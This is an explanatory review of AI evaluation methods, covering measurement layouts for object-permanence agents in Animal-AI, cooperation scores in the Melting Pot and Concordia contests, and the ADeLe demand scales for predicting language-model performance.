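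For agent 6, the layout scored 0.067 and the average scored 0.250. Someone who knew Team A's rule would expect to score about 0.07, so the layout had no room to improve.

A random split also favours predicting an agent's average pass rate, because the held-out items have the same mix of difficulty as the rest. Burden and colleagues argue that the layout's advantage would grow if the mix changed. Agent 6, for example, passed 53% of all items. On a test made up entirely of lava items, predicting 53% would give a Brier score of about 0.28, while predicting 8%, in line with its lava ability, would give about 0.09.

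### Agents that mimic object permanence

Team B concluded that both fraudsters, agents 15 and 16, had object permanence. They had passed 99% and 94% of the items, because going to where the reward was last visible works on every cup and grid task.

The chick tasks are meant to catch this strategy. Voudouris, Liu and colleagues explain in *Investigating Object Permanence in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) that the lights go out while the reward is still midway between the two sides. The agent then has to infer where the reward went, from its path or from which wall is big enough to hide it. The cup and grid tasks catch a different shortcut, which is always going behind the largest wall. An agent that did this would pass many chick tasks, but it would fail the cup tasks, where the walls are the same size, and the grid tasks, which have no walls.

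But only 36 of the 2,188 items were chick tasks with a hidden reward, and the strategy worked on some of those too. Judging by its Brier scores, agent 15 failed about three of the roughly 440 held-out items. The layout also had no meta-feature to distinguish a reward that disappears at its hiding place from one that disappears on the way there, so it could only attribute these failures to chance or to some other weakness.

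Burden and colleagues suggest giving the diagnostic items more weight when an agent does well on everything else. Adding a meta-feature for where the reward was last visible would address the cause more directly, because the layout could then separately estimate the agent's ability to infer an unseen path. Without that meta-feature, adding more items in the same mix would not help much.

They also advise evaluators to treat a large standard deviation as a sign of too few items or a missing capability or bias. That would not have exposed the fraudsters, whose object permanence estimates were 50 with standard deviations of about 1.5, almost the same as for the agent that passed everything. Similarly, Agent 29 passed the cup and chick tasks but no grid tasks, and its estimate was 12 ± 0.34. Team B concluded that it lacked object permanence. Grid tasks have the most hiding places, so an agent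 that fails all of them looks like one that loses track when there are many places to remember.

### Good predictions from a wrong diagnosis

Agent 23 passed all the cup tasks and basic items and failed everything else. Team B thought it was bad at platforms and might have weak object permanence. But the layout did not include the type of task, and the cup tasks are the only object permanence tasks without platforms, so the platform feature in effect separated the cup tasks from the other object permanence tasks.

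As a result, the layout predicted agent 23 almost perfectly, with a Brier score of 0.012 against 0.250 for the average. Held-out items from the same battery could not reveal the mistake, because there too the grid tasks had platforms and the cup tasks did not. A few cup tasks with platforms, or grid tasks without them, would have distinguished between the two explanations.

Team A's own description of agent 23 as having "non-robust" object permanence is also questionable. By the item counts above, the agent failed about 1,070 items, and the reward was hidden in only 227 of them. An agent that fails when the reward is visible has a problem other than object permanence, so Team B was right to look for one.

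The opposite happened with agent 12. Team B correctly identified its bias to the right, but the layout's Brier score was 0.218, only slightly better than the 0.235 from predicting the agent's average pass rate every time. The agent passed 95% of items with the reward on the right, 60% with it in the centre and 30% with it on the left. Predicting from these three rates would score about 0.17 if the positions were equally common.

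The layout may not have got closer because the formula, as printed, adds the side effect to the margin between navigation ability and distance. Agent 12's estimated ability was 52, so for a reward 20 units away the margin is 32, and adding or subtracting 6.3 leaves the chance of success at practically 1. The bias matters only for the most distant rewards. For nearer ones, the layout could account for failures only as noise, which it estimated at 0.35.

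Other errors came from features that Team B had left out. Agent 8 failed 90% of the items in which a wall or other occluder was bright green. The layout did not include colour, and Team B instead reported a slight weakness with lava. Adding colour to the layout would fix this, but the evaluator would have to think of it. The error with agent 17 came from the layout's structure. The agent's only weakness was memory, but the layout makes object permanence depend on memory, so both estimates came out low. For such cases, Burden and colleagues recommend working in stages, estimating each capability on simpler subsets of tasks before adding tasks that combine several.

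### Why the layout underrated near-perfect agents

Agent 1 passed every item, so always predicting its average pass rate gives a perfect Brier score of 0. The layout scored 0.022, the same as predicting a pass with about 85% confidence each time. Predicting the average also beat the layout for agent 5, which passed 90% of the items, and for the two fraudsters.

Burden and colleagues explain this by saying that the layouts start from flat priors and need more items to reach such extreme predictions. But the layout had about 1,750 items to learn from. With a flat prior on a single success rate, 1,750 passes out of 1,750 give an estimate of 1,751/1,752, or 99.94%. Estimating nine quantities instead of one would slow this down, but it seems unlikely to leave the prediction at 85%.

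The published formulas suggest a different cause. The ability scales end before the logistic curve gets close to 1, which also caps the Olympics layout's predicted chance of passing an item at about 0.87. An entrant with that chance on every item would have less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing at least 68 of 69, yet five entrants did.

In the object permanence layout, the cap depends on the item. Visual ability is at most 6 and the demand is 5 minus the size of the reward, so visual performance cannot exceed σ(1.5) = 0.82 for a reward of size 0.5, or σ(2) = 0.88 for size 1. Even with the reward in view, these caps would give agent 1 Brier scores of about 0.033 and 0.014. Its actual score, 0.022, is between the two. Memory ability is at most 4.4 seconds, so when a reward stays hidden for four seconds, memory performance cannot exceed σ(0.4) = 0.60.

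These calculations use the published tables, and the caps would be higher if the code used a steeper curve. The tables also don't match the fitted model exactly, since several memory estimates are 4.8, above the printed maximum. But the estimates suggest that the cap was real. Agent 5's visual ability was estimated at 6, the top of the scale, with a standard deviation of only 0.02. If the curve had flattened before that point, an ability of 5.5 would have explained the results about as well, and the estimate would have been less precise. The narrow spread at the limit suggests that a value above 6 would have fit the results better.

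If this is right, the evaluator would have to extend the ability scales beyond the hardest demand or make the curve steeper, since adding more items would not solve the problem. For example, multiplying the visual margin by five would raise the cap for the smallest rewards from 0.82 to 0.999.

### Real agents and children

Voudouris and colleagues used tasks from the same three families to test subjects that actually move around the arena. They trained agents with two reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and Dreamer-v3, which learn by trial and error from rewards. Dreamer-v3 also learns to predict what will happen next. For comparison, they tested 30 children aged four to seven and a simple "heuristic" agent that heads for any reward it can see and steers around walls, but has no memory. The agents took 4,202 items and the children up to 51.

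The researchers compared pass rates on hidden-reward items with those on controls, where the reward stays visible, without fitting a layout. The table shows these rates for the children, the heuristic agent and Dreamer 3, which had the highest overall pass rate of the learning agents.

| | Cups: visible | Cups: hidden | Grid: visible | Grid: hidden | Chick: visible | Chick: hidden |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
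| Children | 47 | 61 | 71 | 69 | 71 | 68 |
| Heuristic agent | 42 | 11 | 58 | 4 | 68 | 49 |
| Dreamer 3 | 1 | 0 | 70 | 6 | 41 | 21 |

The results are clearest on the grid tasks, where Dreamer 3 did as well as the children when it could see the reward and almost always failed when it could not. But it had trained only on the visible versions, so unfamiliarity with the hidden ones could explain part of the gap. Dreamer 4 had also trained on 300 hidden-reward items across the three families, yet it passed only 6% of the hidden grid items. The cup results don't show whether Dreamer 3 has object permanence, because it failed nearly all the controls too.

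The heuristic agent is a real counterpart to the fraudsters. It has no memory, yet it passed 49% of the hidden chick tasks, more than any of the learning agents. An evaluator who used only those tasks could easily have credited it with some object permanence, but it passed only 4% of the hidden grid tasks, which rules that out.

Trained agents may also be harder to describe with a layout than Team A's simulated ones. Dreamer 3 passed 70% of the visible grid tasks but only 18% of the basic items, even though many of the basic items need simpler movements. A single number for navigation ability cannot represent both results.

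The October 2025 revision of the layouts paper studies such subjects: hand-crafted agents, deep reinforcement learning agents and children. The estimates for hand-crafted agents can still be partly checked, as in the blind test, because the designers know which rules the agents follow. For the children and the trained agents, there are no true values to compare with the estimates.

Newer test sets could make such checks easier. *Training Object Permanence in World Models* (2026), a paper on video-generating models, provides 150 task generators that systematically vary features such as the number of objects and how long they stay out of sight. A layout could use those features as demands.

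## Applying the method to agent contests and language models

Tešić and colleagues applied measurement layouts to cooperation, using data from the Melting Pot contest, in which 23 teams entered agents for simulated two-dimensional worlds. They relied on people's judgments of what each test demanded because no instrument can measure how much forgiveness a situation requires, as an evaluator can measure the distance to a reward.

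### Cooperation in the Melting Pot contest

Each Melting Pot scenario puts an entrant's agents in a physical environment with a group of pre-programmed agents. The organisers tested the final entries on 51 scenarios that they had held back from the teams. They ran most entries 80 times on each scenario, and eight weaker ones 20 times. An entry's score was the average reward per agent.

The scenarios already had 16 yes-or-no labels, from the contest report, for the kinds of cooperation they required. Three of the labels (partner choice, time pressure and ostracism) applied to exactly the same scenarios, and two others (teaching and sanctioning) also matched each other, so Tešić and colleagues kept one label from each group. They also dropped labels that were not associated with lower scores, reasoning that a demand should make a task harder. Seven remained: reciprocity, forgiveness, teaching,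 convention following, time pressure, prosocial newcomers, and being a visitor among the pre-programmed agents.

The layout gives each entry an ability θ_j between 0 and 1 for each label, plus a "base chance" ρ. If δ_ij is 1 when scenario *i* has label *j* and 0 when it doesn't, then:

λ_ij = (1 − δ_ij) ρ + δ_ij θ_j

expected score on scenario *i* = λ_i1 × λ_i2 × … × λ_i7

One of Team 1's entries had an estimated base chance of 0.837, a reciprocity ability of 0.416 and a visitor ability of 0.974. In a scenario with no labels, its expected score is 0.837^7, or 0.29. If the scenario requires only reciprocity, one of the seven factors becomes 0.416 and the expected score falls to 0.14. If the only label is "visitor", the expected score rises to 0.33, so being a visitor was not a demand for this entry.

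Tešić and colleagues compared the layout with three assessors, which are separate models trained to predict a system's results from the task's features. The assessors were a linear regression, XGBoost (which adds up many small decision trees) and tabPFN (a neural network for small tables). For nearly all entries, the layout and the assessors predicted scores better than the entry's mean score did. XGBoost and tabPFN were slightly more accurate than the layout. No method predicted well for several entries, so the paper discusses profiles only where the layout's R² on test data exceeded 0.25, meaning it explained over a quarter of the variance in scores.

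These results do not show how well the layout would predict performance in new scenarios. Tešić and colleagues averaged scores over blocks of five episodes, which gave most entries 16 results per scenario and 816 in all. They tested on 163 of these. Because 163 is not a multiple of 16, the split must have divided at least one scenario between the training and test data, and a random split would divide nearly all of them. The repetition also makes the ability estimates look too certain, because 16 blocks of one scenario are not 16 independent tests of forgiveness.

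The higher-scoring entries had higher base chances but not consistently higher abilities. Some lower-scoring entries did better on reciprocity and convention following. Tešić and colleagues suggest that the leading entries gained much of their lead in scenarios where cooperation brought no advantage. They also cite the contest report's finding that the winner used a hard-coded policy tailored to each environment.

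The hard-coded policy is good evidence that the winner had no general skill at cooperating. The base chances are weaker evidence. Few labels apply to any one scenario, so most of the seven factors usually equal ρ, and an entry with high scores will get a high base chance almost automatically. Six of the original labels were dropped only because they were not associated with lower scores, so a scenario with none of the remaining seven may still require cooperation. Tešić and colleagues acknowledge that general competence could also explain the pattern. They warn that the labels are sparse and overlap, which may be why entries hardly differed in teaching, forgiveness or time pressure. They also warn that the layout ignores differences between environments.

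### Language-model agents in the Concordia contest

In a later contest, language-model agents negotiated and acted in text. Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*. In the contest, 25 teams wrote code around the same small model, Gemma 2 9B, and the organisers tested the agents on 14 held-out scenarios from five environments: a reality show, friends choosing a pub, haggling over fruit, workers deciding whether to strike, and villages negotiating an alliance.

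The designers labelled the environments before the contest began, so the results could not influence their choice of labels. But Smith and colleagues then kept only the labels associated with lower scores, as in the Melting Pot study. They also added a yes-or-no feature for each environment and another for whether the entrant's agents were in the majority or the minority.

According to the layouts, persuasion was the main ability that separated the best agents from a simple baseline agent, while the lowest-scoring agents were weak at discouraging antisocial behavior. The evidence for persuasion is hard to interpret because the designers listed it as applying to every environment except haggling, so an agent that persuades well looks the same as one that does relatively badly at haggling. Agent 23's misdiagnosis in the blind test had a similar cause. More haggling scenarios would not help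 unless some of them required persuasion.

The layouts predicted scores about as well as linear regression but less well than XGBoost. For some agents, all three did worse than always predicting the agent's mean training score. Smith and colleagues show profiles only for agents whose layout reached a test R² of at least 0.35.

### Prediction against explanation

Tešić and colleagues had already argued that assessors cannot replace layouts. XGBoost does not show how each feature affects the result. It can also learn patterns that make no sense for a capability, such as success at low and high demands but failure in between. They also argued that a logistic regression's coefficients change with the mix of test items.

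The first two arguments are reasonable, but the third does not favour the layout used for Melting Pot. Taking the logarithm of its formula gives:

log(expected score) = 7 log ρ + Σ_j δ_ij log(θ_j / ρ)

This is a regression on the labels, with a constant and one coefficient for each label. It differs from an ordinary linear regression mainly in that its effects multiply instead of adding up and are limited in size. If a regression's coefficients are not capabilities, it is hard to see why these would be. The argument works better for Animal-AI, where navigation ability is a distance, than for yes-or-no labels, which have no scale on which to place an ability.

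An evaluator who wants explanations can still use an assessor such as XGBoost to check a layout. XGBoost can use combinations of labels, so when it predicts better than the layout, the labels probably contain information that the layout's formula leaves out. When XGBoost also predicts poorly, the problem is more likely to be the labels or too little data. XGBoost is the better choice for someone who only needs to predict scores on similar scenarios.

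### General scales for language models

The contest labels apply only to the contests. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025; published in *Nature* in 2026), Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, including Burden and Hernández-Orallo, propose scales for any text task. The paper also compares the demands of items with the abilities of a system, but without fitting a measurement layout.

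The scales come from 18 rubrics, or written scoring guides. Eleven cover cognitive abilities such as attention, logical reasoning and understanding other minds, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two measure atypicality (how unlikely the item is to have appeared in books or online) and volume (how long the item takes). Volume matters because ten easy sums, marked as a single item, give a model ten chances to make a mistake without requiring more mathematical ability than one sum would.

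Each rubric runs from 0 to 5+, with three example items per level. Zhou and colleagues also record how hard each item is to guess, which is 75% for a four-option question.

GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, applied the rubrics to 16,108 items from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, producing 289,944 ratings. The resulting test set is called ADeLe, for "annotated demand levels". The ratings showed that many benchmarks do not isolate what they are meant to measure. For example, a civil service examination described as a test of logical reasoning also had considerable demand levels on most of the other scales.

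To estimate an ability, Zhou and colleagues use only the items on which no other demand is higher than the one they are measuring. They calculate the model's success rate at each level of that demand and fit a falling logistic curve to the results. The ability is roughly the level at which the model succeeds half the time. For knowledge of natural science, Llama-3.1-405B had an ability of 4.3, based on about 3,800 items, of which it got 62% right. Adding copies of the hardest items to the test would lower that percentage but not the ability.

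Across 15 models, knowledge depended mostly on model size. Models trained to reason step by step improved at logic and mathematics, but also at identifying relevant information and understanding other minds. The finding about other minds is based on only about 300 items.

This way of reading abilities has two weaknesses. First, an item rated 4 on both logic and abstraction counts toward both curves. If most items that require abstraction also require logic, a model that is bad at logic will seem bad at abstraction too. With a layout that multiplied the two abilities, other items could show which one the model lacked. Second, some estimated abilities are higher than 5, although the ratings stop at 5+. These estimates depend on how the curve continues beyond the data, which Zhou and colleagues settle partly by assuming that success falls to zero at level 20.

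### Predicting answers to new questions

To predict whether a language model will succeed on a question, Zhou and colleagues trained a separate assessor for each model. Each assessor is a random forest, which averages many decision trees, and it uses the 18 demand ratings and the guessing measure as inputs. They compared it with a random forest that used numerical representations of the words in each question, and with a Llama model that they fine-tuned to predict success from the question text.

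The table gives two measures, averaged over the 15 models with more weight on the more accurate ones. AUROC is the probability that an assessor ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Calibration error is the average gap between predicted probabilities and actual success rates.

| Test items | Demand ratings | Word representations | Fine-tuned Llama |
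| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| From the same tasks | 0.839 / 0.011 | 0.805 / 0.032 | 0.840 / 0.043 |
| From new tasks | 0.810 / 0.022 | 0.740 / 0.047 | 0.788 / 0.075 |
| From new benchmarks | 0.747 / 0.037 | 0.480 / 0.114 | 0.692 / 0.121 |

On familiar tasks, the predictor trained on demand ratings ranked items as well as the fine-tuned model did and gave better probabilities. Once the ratings existed, training it took four seconds, compared with 300 hours on a graphics processor for the fine-tuned model. On new tasks and benchmarks, where evaluators most need predictions, it also ranked items better than the fine-tuned model.

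The demand ratings had a smaller advantage over the fine-tuned model for some of the reasoning models. On new benchmarks, the AUROC for OpenAI's o1 was 0.710 with the demand ratings and 0.704 with the fine-tuned model, compared with 0.826 and 0.740 for GPT-4o. Zhou and colleagues attribute part of the decline on new benchmarks to a shortage of items hard enough for the strongest models.

In a summary for Microsoft, the ADeLe Team reports about 88% accuracy in predicting the performance of GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. This figure may refer to AUROC, which was 0.882 for GPT-4o and 0.870 for Llama-3.1-405B on familiar tasks. An AUROC of 0.88 does not mean that 88% of the predictions were correct.

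The random forest learns directly from the ratings and never uses the ability profiles, so its good predictions do not show that the profiles are right. A layout, by contrast, predicts from the profile itself, including its uncertainty. In the supplement to the *Nature* paper, Zhou and colleagues say they could have combined abilities and demands much as Burden and colleagues did, but built separate assessors instead.

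They did try a simple version of this. For each scale, they calculated σ(ability − demand), then combined the 18 results and the guessing measure with a generalised mean. The best of the three exponents they report, 0.25, gave an AUROC of 0.757 and a calibration error of 0.106. An ordinary logistic regression on the ratings scored 0.801 and 0.020. The profiles therefore have some predictive value, but this method loses much of the information in the ratings. A fitted layout might do better, since this formula gives every scale the same weight and every curve the same steepness.

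Some of the predictability has little to do with cognitive ability. In another test, a random forest that used only atypicality, volume and the guessing measure reached an AUROC of 0.742 on familiar tasks. Using all the other features instead gave 0.827.

### What automatic labelling solves and what it risks

Expert annotation is one of the main costs of a layout, and few evaluators could pay people to make nearly 290,000 ratings. A language model can rate the tasks in a new benchmark at little cost, and anyone can reapply the same rubrics. These ratings would help layouts as much as assessors, because a layout could use them as its demands.

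To check GPT-4o's ratings, Zhou and colleagues had five people rate a sample of items and agree on a level for each. The match between this consensus and GPT-4o averaged 0.86 across the scales. The preprint calls this figure an index of agreement in one place and a rank correlation in another. The difference matters because a labeller that rated every item one level too high would have a perfect rank correlation with the consensus but would shift every ability estimate by about one level.

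Random errors in the ratings make predictions worse, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge. Systematic errors are harder to detect. If GPT-4o rates tricky questions as easy, models that get them wrong will seem less able than they are. An assessor can learn to partly correct for such errors if they are consistent, so good predictions do not rule them out. Atypicality ratings are especially uncertain because a labeller cannot tell from a question whether another model was trained on it.

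Even a perfect labeller can only rate what the rubrics describe, so two phrasings of a question may get the same ratings even if a model answers only one correctly. The levels are also debatable. According to the supplement, an item is at level *l* if a group of 10^l people would have a better than 95% chance of including someone who answers it correctly. Yet the preprint suggests that a classic false-belief task may be at level 4 for understanding other minds. In this task, Sally leaves a marble in a basket, Anne moves it, and the test-taker has to say where Sally will look. Most five-year-olds can do this, so a group far smaller than the 10,000 people implied by level 4 would be enough.

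The 15 models are now old. In its summary, the ADeLe Team also reports that GPT-5 improved on standard models in logic, mathematics and interpreting what users want, but newer models have since overtaken it. Newer models need harder items, because o1 already answered 84% of the test set correctly. Zhou and colleagues propose a second set of rubrics that would divide the current 5+ category into levels from 5 to 10+ and leave the existing ratings unchanged.

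### From capabilities to propensities

A system can also fail at something it is able to do, for example because it tends to take too many risks. In the forum post *recent progress on the science of evaluations*, a co-author of the general scales paper writes that extending the method to such tendencies, or propensities, could be useful for alignment and control evaluations. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) reports that adding propensities to capabilities improves predictions of performance. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) provides rubrics and test items for 28 propensities on a scale from −3 to +3. Each item has a lower and an upper limit because a system can have too little or too much of a propensity. The battery paper also describes an earlier test that added estimated propensities to the 18 ADeLe ratings in a random forest. The items in that test came from sources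 such as the SAT and the LSAT, two American admissions tests, so it provides little evidence on whether propensities would help predict harmful behavior.
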